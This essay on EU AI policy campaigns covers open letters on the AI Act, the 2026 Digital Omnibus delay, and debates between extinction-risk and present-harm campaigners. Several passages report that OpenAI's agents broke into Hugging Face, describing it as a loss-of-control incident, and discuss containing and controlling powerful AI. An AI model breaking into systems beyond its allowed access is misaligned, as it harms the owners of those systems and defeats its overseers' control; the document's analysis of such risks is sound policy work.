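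In another letter, the same camp estimated that such rules would affect fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million, while thousands of European businesses might use the models (The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame*). This was a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. It also described the tiered compromise that Spain was already promoting. Gary Marcus, an American scientist who signed the letter, called that compromise "obvious and correct".

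These appeals were not fully independent of one another. Signatories of the Italian letter and of the one about 20 companies argued in almost the same words that model cards and voluntary codes are not enough because nobody can enforce them. Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society, signed the Italian letter and also wrote in Le Monde that regulation would give European models a "trust label". Researchers also recruited one another. Malizia, for example, sent Italian colleagues a link to an open letter to EU legislators and asked them to sign and share it.

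The other side was just as organised. LeCun and Mistral's adviser Cédric O published an opinion article in five outlets, co-signed by more than 150 researchers, entrepreneurs and business leaders. Companies also wrote directly to the negotiators in a *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023), supporting the Act's general aims but asking for "proportionate regulation".

### 2025: defending the code, and a protest against hype

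By June 2025 the dispute had moved to the code of practice. On 25 June, Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 40 academics and civil society organisations told Ursula von der Leyen in a letter that the main developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn Against Industry Pressure*. Hinton and Acemoglu had won Nobel prizes the year before, which made the letter easier to publicise.

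*Open Letter*, from the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, describes what is apparently the same appeal. ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, signed the appeal, which demanded that von der Leyen resist last-minute attacks on the code. The experts finished the code 15 days after the CAIDP letter. By then, participants outside the large companies had sent their last written comments, so the scientists were trying to prevent further cuts to a text that most of them had probably not seen.

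In November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract her claim, made that May, that AI would probably approach human reasoning the following year. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that they thought she was relying on technology bosses' marketing. They also asked her to examine what companies say about their products and seek impartial evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Within a week, the letter had more than 200 signatories.

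In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, the organisers, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), worried about money and the environment, citing plans to triple the EU's data centre capacity and a Commission project to use generative AI, which would cost about €7 million over three years. Birhane had also signed the April 2023 brief, so she was not arguing that developers should go unregulated. A legislator can reject predictions of superintelligence and still want to hold companies responsible for the models they sell.

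The protest seems to have had little effect on von der Leyen, who called for pacing frontier AI ten months later. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in made it harder to dismiss the loss of control over AI as pure speculation, though it didn't show that AI could reason like a human.

### 2026: appeals beyond Brussels

The largest scientific appeal of 2026 was not addressed to the EU. Its 463 signatories came from 34 countries and included Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The appeal, published on 13 October, asked developers to keep models capable of cyber attacks off the internet by default, a practice called air gapping. The signatories also wanted an international body to set containment standards, record failures and eventually publish them, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

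Four days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). That is doubtful for incident reporting, because the Act may not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and a developer that does report one tells officials, not the public. LeCun, who did not sign the October letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of an existential risk. His argument does not count against the part of the letter about air gapping, which is an engineering precaution.

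Debate about superintelligence has reached EU politics mainly through international campaigns. Three MEPs backed a global statement on superintelligence in October 2025, alongside Hinton and four other Nobel laureates, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The AI Act does not ban superintelligence. The closest official step to a ban came in November 2026, when MEPs called for an international agreement on AI modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

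LeCun did sign a letter to EU leaders that month, with 58 other scientists and entrepreneurs, including the economist Philippe Aghion and the chief executives of DeepL and ElevenLabs. The signatories wanted a dedicated AI budget for 2028–34 and "binding cuts to red tape", according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The letter gives no figure for the budget, which governments and MEPs are still negotiating.

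### Did the letters make the difference?

The letters of 2023 and June 2025 preceded a final text, so readers can compare what the signatories asked for with what they got.

| Appeal | Addressed to | Main demand | Text adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now group, April 2023 | EU legislators | Duties on original developers, with no escape by disclaimer | Such duties, but with a narrower definition |
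| LAION, 2023 | European Parliament | Protection for open-source research | Less paperwork for open models, except the most powerful |
| Executives, June 2023 | Commission, Council and Parliament | Oversight by industry experts instead of rigid compliance | Binding duties and fines, light for most models |
| AI4People, November 2023 | Macron, Meloni and Scholz | Law instead of self-regulation | Law, with a voluntary code to help companies comply |
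| Italian researchers, November 2023 | Italian government | Clear rules for generative models | Rules for all general-purpose models |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, November 2023 | German government | Foundation models covered by the Act | Covered, with heavier duties for the most capable |
| Hinton, Acemoglu and others, June 2025 | Von der Leyen | No surrender to industry pressure over the code | Stricter outside testing than in the December draft, but less publication |

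The scientists who wanted regulation did well in 2023. But before the November letters, Parliament had already voted for rules on foundation models and Spain had proposed tiers. It would be much better evidence of influence if a new idea had appeared first in a letter and then in a draft, and none of the scientists' main demands clearly did. The executives proposed something new, a body of industry experts, but the legislators did not adopt it.

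Negotiators were still deadlocked the day after two of the November letters. Germany and Italy later gave way, and the known reasons are coalition politics and the lack of an Italian start-up to protect. The Italian letter may have helped in Rome, because in it Italian researchers told ministers that regulation would benefit Italian companies, but no minister is known to have said that it helped.

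The letters may have mattered more for what they prevented. Companies could not claim that science was on their side when two of the three Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio, publicly disagreed with the third. MEPs who refused self-regulation could cite the two scientists, which gave them some protection against the charge that they did not understand the technology. This is plausible but hard to prove without the negotiators' testimony.

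The effect of the executives' letter is similarly hard to judge. In November 2023 the three governments took a position fairly close to the letter's, but Mistral and Aleph Alpha had also been meeting officials in private.

### Advice from inside

In 2023 Bengio was one of many people who signed the open letters. A year later he was chairing a working group on the code of practice, where he could propose wording and answer developers' objections. The code's final requirement for independent testing is much more specific than anything in the letters.

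Even so, the chairs had to write something that companies would sign, and they could only recommend how many people the AI Office should hire to enforce it.

The AI Act also gives scientists a permanent role through its scientific panel, which helps the AI Office develop tests and advises it on which models pose systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission set out to recruit 60 experts for the panel. Members must be independent of AI developers, which makes the panel almost the opposite of the industry body that executives had wanted.

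The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a reasoned warning that names the developer and sets out the facts. It can do the same if a model seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk but the Commission has not designated it as such. The Commission may then investigate the model and order changes.

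The open letters could not trigger any of these steps, however famous the signatories. But the Act does not require the Commission to act on an alert or publish it either.

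## Could campaigners stop the EU from delaying and simplifying the AI Act?

Campaigners could not stop the delay. In July 2025 they asked the European Commission not to postpone or reopen the AI Act, but a year later the EU had done both, through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They had more success on the details, because MEPs and national governments kept several duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. The duties for general-purpose models also remained almost unchanged.

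The delay concerns the rules for "high-risk" AI. This includes AI used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits, and AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Under the original timetable, the rules would have applied to sensitive uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027.

### Who wanted a delay?

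In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because of its complex digital regulation. The Commission then made simplifying rules a priority in many areas of law. A year after his report, Draghi called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI.

Some governments were already pressing for a delay. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, drafted proposals that included "stopping the clock" on parts of the AI Act, according to Pinsent Masons. The EU had recently postponed companies' duties to check and report on sustainability in the same way. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, argued that Europe could lose the technology race if it went ahead with the Act. Founders and investors cited him on 1 July when they asked for a pause until the law was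 clearer, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

The best-known appeal came two days later, from the heads of companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. According to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), the 46 signatories wanted a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 industrial leaders and AI companies. In a passage quoted by Silicon Canals, they argued that a pause would show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness.

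The Commission at first refused to delay the Act. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned, but on 19 November the Commission proposed delaying those for high-risk systems.

US Vice President JD Vance had also attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February, as The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* notes. In August Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. He objected mainly to taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, and did not name the AI Act. The threat may have made the Commission more willing to compromise, but European companies and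 governments had already asked for this delay.

### The case for waiting

The AI Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. A hiring system must be accurate and robust, for example, and its developer must look for bias in the training data. Technical standards are meant to turn these requirements into procedures that engineers can follow, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. But the standards bodies were late, and many governments had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules or approved the organisations that would certify some of the systems.

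A company could in principle have complied without standards, but it would have had to guess how much testing was enough, and it might have paid to redo the work when the standard came out. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having standards and guidelines ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

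This is a good argument for postponing the high-risk rules. It was much weaker for general-purpose models, because the experts finished the code of practice a week after the chief executives' letter. It also doesn't explain why the Commission proposed to permanently drop other duties, such as entering a product in a public database, which a company can do without a technical standard.

### The letters against delay

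On 9 July 2025 consumer groups, digital-rights groups and academics wrote to three commissioners, asking them not to delay or reopen the Act. EDRi drafted the letter with BEUC, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). EDRi counted 52 signatories, while Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reported 43 associations, probably because it left out the individual experts.

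According to Kroet's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025), the signatories warned that a delay would undermine important ways of holding companies and public bodies accountable. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they answered the complaint about standards by calling the demand for a pause "especially regrettable" because industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late.

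The accusation is plausible, because large companies have far more people on the standards committees than charities do. But it applies only to the companies that sat on those committees. A small software firm that had never sent anyone to a meeting would still have had no standard to follow in August 2026.

The signatories also objected that the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, which is meant to give civil society and others a formal say under the Act in how officials apply it. Article 19, EDRi and 29 other organisations wrote to Virkkunen again on 23 September to ask her to enforce the Act on time, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*.

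The campaign continued after the Commission published its proposal. Groups such as La Quadrature du Net in France and the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland supported Amnesty's 2026 open letter, *Safeguard the AI Act*, which cited a March joint statement by Europe's equality bodies and national human rights institutions. The dispute over the Advisory Forum was still going on in April. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty, BEUC and other groups protested against the delay and the lack of transparency about it in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

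### Why was there no impact assessment?

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing several options and estimating who would gain or lose from each. Campaigners asked in July for an impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation, according to Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Attempts to delay the AI Act are a threat to democracy*, but the Commission didn't carry out the assessment.

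The European Commission gave its reasons in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives that it could usefully compare. It published a shorter staff paper instead. It expected the changes to save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million, and did not expect them to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights.

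The claim about alternatives soon proved wrong. Within about four months, both Parliament and the Council had rejected the Commission's method of setting the new deadline and chosen another. The claim about rights is also doubtful, because under the original timetable the Act would have protected an applicant whom biased software rejects in early 2027.

The Commission had consulted people, though, receiving 513 responses to a call for evidence that autumn and 718 to three related consultations earlier in the year. But smaller meetings, where participants could discuss wording with officials, were harder for campaigners to get into. In an interview for *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described one meeting with 11 or 12 participants, only one of whom represented civil society.

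### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to its own confirmation that standards or other guidance were ready. The rules would apply to sensitive uses six months after that confirmation and to products after 12 months, as Borg Bugeja (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*. If the standards never arrived, the rules would still apply to sensitive uses from December 2027 and to products from August 2028.

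The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March. Both replaced the condition with fixed dates, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. Companies would know when they had to comply, but the fixed dates were the latest that the Commission's plan would have allowed. If officials had confirmed in December 2026 that the standards were ready, hiring software would have had to comply by June 2027. The fixed date gives it six more months. On the deadline, the campaigners got nothing better than the original proposal, and possibly something worse.

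MEPs had a strong bargaining position on everything else. The high-risk rules for sensitive uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 unless a new law was in force by then, so anyone who wanted a delay needed Parliament's agreement quickly. The negotiators missed their target of late April because they disagreed about regulated products, Mondaq reports. They reached a deal on 7 May, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU published the law on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

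The table's final column follows the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because the campaigners opposed any reopening of the Act, they mostly asked to keep its existing provisions.

| Issue | Original rule | Commission's proposal | Campaigners' demand | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or guidance are ready, and by December 2027 at the latest | No delay | 2 December 2027 |
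| Deadline for products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or guidance are ready, and by August 2028 at the latest | No delay | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of systems in sensitive fields that the developer considers low-risk | Compulsory, in an EU database | No registration | Keep it | Compulsory, with less information |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff understand AI well enough | Governments and the Commission encourage companies to train staff | Keep companies' duty | Companies must take steps to support learning, but need not guarantee any particular level |
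| Sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health | Developers of high-risk systems may use it to find and correct bias, if strictly necessary | Developers and users of any AI may do so, if necessary | No reopening of the rule | Developers and users of any AI may do so, if strictly necessary and with the original safeguards |
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models, and systems whose developer also made the model | Sole supervisor of most such systems, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines | Prompt enforcement, with civil society involved | Sole supervisor, with detailed powers and more exceptions |

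### What did the opposition prevent?

The register is the clearest success. A company that sells a tool for sorting job applications might decide for itself that the tool is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow clerical task. Under the Commission's proposal, the company would not have had to disclose the tool publicly, so a journalist or trade union would have had little chance to question its decision. Now it must register the tool and name the exemption it relies on. It no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons, though national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

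Companies kept a duty on AI literacy, but a much weaker one. A firm that gives its staff a poor online course could argue that it has taken steps to support their learning.

The data rule involved a conflict between two rights. An employer can't easily tell whether software disadvantages applicants from an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to one, yet few people want employers or software companies to hold such information. According to Mandarà and Gogni's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, the European data protection authorities supported simpler rules in principle but asked for stronger safeguards, and Parliament followed them by proposing stricter conditions. A company must now show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It must also keep the information from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

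Campaigners cannot claim all the credit for these changes, because the data protection authorities had the clearest influence on the data rule and national governments also wanted fixed deadlines. But MEPs had at least learned from the letters, well before they began amending the proposal, that dozens of organisations would object if they approved it unchanged.

### The systems that may never have to comply

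The delay will have effects beyond the new start dates because the high-risk rules exempt any system already on the market when they take effect, unless its developer later makes significant changes to the design. The original Act had the same exemption, but developers now have 16 more months to release exempt systems for sensitive uses and 12 more months for products.

The new law also clarifies that the exemption covers a whole model line. If a company sells its first copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

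Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, told Soares that this was a loophole that would encourage companies to release their riskiest systems early, because those carried the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software, for example, might stay outside it indefinitely.

Products could stay exempt indefinitely, but for many this is unlikely. Developers update software often, and a hiring system that hasn't changed since 2027 will be hard to sell in 2032. The dispute will therefore be about which changes count as "significant". Companies have an incentive to call a new version a minor update, and an authority would have to notice and disagree.

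### New bans on sexual images

Parliament and the Council added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. From 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use AI to make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Both bans apply to "nudifier" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. They can also apply to a general system such as xAI's Grok, which is not sold for that purpose. Its developer would break the law if users could predictably and repeatedly produce such images without much technical skill and the developer had no adequate safeguards. Filters, training the model to refuse, and a way for victims to report abuse can all count as safeguards. A person who uses an ordinary image generator for lawful work is not liable if its developer failed to install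 safeguards.

These are the only major parts of the new law that make the AI Act stricter. They also gave MEPs something to present to voters alongside a long list of delays and exemptions. Parliament put the ban on nudifiers in the headline of its announcement of the deal.

### Where were the AI safety groups?

Digital-rights and consumer groups led the opposition. ControlAI and PauseAI did not help draft the July letter, and it is unclear how many organisations concerned mainly with extreme risks signed it.

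The AI safety groups had the most to lose in July 2025, when the chief executives wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models as well. The Commission refused, and both its November proposal and the final law left those duties unchanged. The main related change is that the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity throughout the EU, but legislators considered the codes' legal effect limited anyway. A small organisation worried about human extinction therefore had little reason to work on the deadlines for rules on hiring software, though none of these groups is known to have given this reason.

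Campaigners may even gain from the new law. When one company or corporate group makes both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office is now normally the only supervisor of both. It can inspect premises, demand information and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions when it finds a breach. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and in areas such as policing, border control and the courts. If they suspect that a company supervised by the AI Office is breaking the rules, they can ask the office to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

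This arrangement suits campaigners who want one well-informed regulator, provided the regulator has enough staff. The Commission estimated that the additional work would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other posts. The law requires the AI Office to have "adequate" resources, but sets no figure and leaves funding to the EU's budget negotiations.

### What is still in dispute?

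The new law satisfied few of the people who had argued about it. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry thought the EU was deregulating too slowly, while digital-rights groups thought it had gone too far. A critic of the high-risk rules calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) and argues that Brussels has only bought time. She has a point, because most of the high-risk requirements are unchanged. That is bad news for companies that wanted lighter duties, but campaigners still have most of the original law to defend.

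Industrial machinery is an exception. The negotiators moved it out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and into the EU's separate law on machine safety, a change the Commission had not proposed. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into that law, to apply by August 2028, and until it does, nobody can check whether the protection is equivalent.

Makers of other products could also get relief from the Act. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where existing safety law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the Act's requirements for those products. Makers of medical devices and toys have a strong incentive to argue that their sector's law is good enough. Parliament or the Council can veto the limits within three months but cannot amend them, so campaigners will need to influence the Commission's draft.

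The law's preamble calls on the Commission to have guidance and other support ready "in due time", but the new deadlines no longer depend on that support being ready. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies could again argue for a delay, as they did successfully in 2025, but granting one would require another law.

The AI changes were also part of a larger package. The Commission wants to amend the EU's main privacy law, the rules on cookies and the Data Act, and estimates that the package will save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Those proposals went forward separately, without the pressure of an August deadline. EDRi and its allies are fighting over them against many of the same companies.

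## Where do the campaigners disagree with one another?

ControlAI wants governments to treat superintelligence as a threat to human survival. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, thinks the idea already gets too much attention. Both want the law to bind AI companies, but they prioritize different harms. Campaigners also disagree about how much to demand and whether to advise the people in power or put public pressure on them.

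### Extinction or present harms?

AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI poses long-term risks, but its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to how some campaigners weigh them. It criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should dominate today's decisions. On this view, a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now, such as welfare software that wrongly stops somebody's benefits, because the calculation counts everyone who might ever live. The 1 per cent also comes from asking experts about something that has never happened, so nobody can check it as they could check the odds on a coin, through repeated tosses.

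ControlAI's case does not depend on longtermism, though. Miotti warns about people who are alive today, and 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people is 80 million. Doubts about the probability itself are harder to answer. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, call the plausibility of AI surpassing human control "highly contested".

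AlgorithmWatch also suspects that companies find extinction a convenient subject because their profits are safe unless AI escapes control, and profits won't matter if everyone is dead. That may explain why a company would rather fund research on future systems than fix a biased product, but it doesn't explain support for a criminal ban on superintelligence, which would directly threaten the leading developers' plans.

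The usual reply to AlgorithmWatch is that the same rules serve both causes. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute says that only those who develop and deploy AI agents can be responsible for what the agents do, because nobody else could have changed the outcome. Mandatory testing before release could reveal a model's bias against older job applicants as well as its ability to hack, and a developer liable for both would have a reason to fix both.

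Some harms are also hard to put in either category. Breese mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have escalated into warfare, which is a present failure with a potentially catastrophic result. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more generally that the damage existing AI does to society can make other threats to humanity worse. Loi and colleagues similarly describe how human rights violations can erode democracy and leave a society unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They complain that longtermists give this process far less attention than they give to AI escaping control.

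The two camps cooperated on the April 2023 policy brief that both Timnit Gebru and Dan Hendrycks signed, because placing duties on the original developer suited both. Such agreement is harder once someone has to spend money. A regulator with a small staff has to decide whether to first test AI systems for biological weapons risks, which requires biologists and tight security, or for unfair hiring, which requires data on applicants.

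### Does one worry crowd out the other?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts people from present risks, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Some participants read five short news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

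The items about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They slightly increased concern about immediate harms in the first experiment and did not reduce it in the third. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever items they had read.

The second experiment was the exception. It was also the only one with British participants, who made up half of its 3,000. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and did not find the effect, but all its participants were American, so it doesn't settle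 the question for Britain.

There is therefore little evidence that hearing about extinction makes people indifferent to bias or lost jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the study to argue that readers should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. But reading five news items does not test how ministries allocate limited budgets or how parliaments allocate limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the study leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that an influential agenda can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

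AlgorithmWatch made a similar complaint about Bletchley in *AI Safety Summit*, arguing that wealthy and powerful interests already had a voice and that Britain did not need to throw "even more weight behind the frontier risks narrative".

Several later decisions seem to fit the complaint. Britain left bias out of the AI Security Institute's new remit. The EU code required companies to assess loss of control in every case, but did not require the same for discrimination. The EU also delayed its rules for hiring software but not those for general-purpose models.

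However, safety campaigners are not known to have asked for any of these changes, and ministers or companies had their own reasons for wanting each. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

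Campaigners who fear extinction may need to campaign on AI's more immediate harms to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

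### Ban, test or slow down?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes a comparison with driving, in which a pause means braking and pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

Miotti replied that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, so building one more slowly only postpones the disaster. In June, his colleague Amadori had objected to an earlier essay by Dario Amodei. Amadori argued in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. The attack on Hugging Face a month later supports his argument, because no rule about public release would have stopped it.

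The AI Futures Project, an American research group, shares much of ControlAI's fear, but it argues that people can't prevent superintelligence and can only delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

| Demand | Backed by | What a company planning a much stronger model would face | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | ControlAI | It could go ahead only if the model stayed below the legal line | Officials can recognise the line in advance, and other countries join |
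| Pause | PauseAI | It would have to wait until people know how to make such models safe | The major powers agree and can check on one another |
| Slower pace | AI Futures Project, Dario Amodei | It could go ahead, but later or in smaller steps | The extra time produces better methods of control |
| Information, testing and emergency powers | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | It could go ahead, but would have to manage known risks | Officials learn of a danger early enough to act |

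ControlAI and the supporters of a slower pace disagree mainly about whether more time would help anyone learn to control powerful AI. The AI Security Institute's directors told Andy Burnham that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want. This supports ControlAI's description of the present, but it does not show that nobody will find out by 2040. Amodei believes that people can build powerful AI safely, but he cannot prove this either.

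Even if Miotti is right about control, he goes too far in claiming that a slower pace would do nothing. ControlAI wants governments to negotiate a ban country by country, and a few more years would help with that. A better reason for campaigners to distrust pacing is that it might satisfy politicians who would otherwise consider a ban.

Some supporters of a ban would eventually lift it. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, joined more than 800 prominent people in 2025 in calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public consents. PauseAI takes a similar position but would stop work at a lower level of capability.

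The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes measures that the British government could begin now. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a framework modelled on Britain's biological security plans. The government would secure access to information about threats from frontier AI, and government and companies would both manage the known threats. Officials would regularly rehearse a national response with the leading AI companies, and the government would have strong legal powers to direct that response in an emergency. Britain could set up most of this without a treaty, and it would be useful in a severe AI-assisted cyber attack even if nobody built a superintelligence.

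Testing is a weak point in plans that let AI development continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. ControlAI's proposed ban has the same problem, because it also depends on judging what a model could do.

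A pause or a ban also depends on countries being able to detect cheating. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that at present they could, because one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best chips and the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. As chips and algorithms improve, however, a developer may need much less equipment, which would leave inspectors with less to look for. This gives supporters of a ban a reason to hurry, but a ban might also become harder to enforce every year.

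### Two designs for one bill

Campaigners disagree about which systems a British AI bill should cover. They have not yet had to argue over the wording, because the government has never published a bill.

ControlAI asks supporters to demand a "surgical AI Bill" and has presented a full draft to the prime minister's office. Holmes argues that a partial approach limited to particular domains "can no longer be accepted", and quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute in support of a bill for AI in general. A clause covering only the most powerful models could give ControlAI much of what it wants, but it would not help someone refused a loan by a simple algorithm. A clause covering all AI would help both, but it would give many more companies and government departments a reason to delay the bill, as copyright did in 2025.

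The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposes a compromise in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. It argues that a bill on frontier safety is justified only if ministers also give existing regulators more money and publish a plan for closing the other gaps in the law. Groups that campaign on present harms might still worry that ministers would pass the frontier bill and then lose interest in the plan.

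The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended both a general law and a ban rather than choosing between them. The two aims are compatible, but the government may find time for only one AI bill in a parliamentary session.

### Inside or outside?

ControlAI complains that other plans to prevent superintelligence work "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the person who devised ControlAI's plan, attributes the disagreement to different views of what stops politicians from acting. It argues that think tanks behave as if politicians knew the argument about superintelligence and needed a respectable messenger to persuade them, when most had never heard it.

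ControlAI's briefings offer some support for this explanation, since most of the lawmakers its staff met knew little about AI and about a third signed its statement. The explanation fits ministers less well, because they had heard the warning by late 2025 and a year later had still not introduced a bill.

ControlAI asks lawmakers for public signatures so that their colleagues can see they share the concern. Its paper *What We Learned from Briefing 140 Lawmakers* calls this building "common knowledge". A policy institute's private briefing paper can't do this.

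Groups that work from inside can influence details that public campaigns rarely affect. Yoshua Bengio's role in drafting the EU code is the clearest example. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would also need the companies' cooperation for its emergency exercises.

Anthropic's record provides some evidence about how far to trust the companies. Amodei proposed strong American legislation in November 2026, and Common Dreams reports that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an American legal research group, pointed out that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested writing the bill Amodei described and seeing whether Anthropic would publicly back it.

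AlgorithmWatch and ControlAI disagree sharply about extinction risk, but both distrust AI companies. Loi and colleagues write that developers can use safety research to look responsible while avoiding accountability for present harms. Miotti published a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI".

A critic on an online forum accused ControlAI's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" about existential risk. Miotti replied that they had talked about the risk for years, and cited an article he wrote for TIME in 2023.
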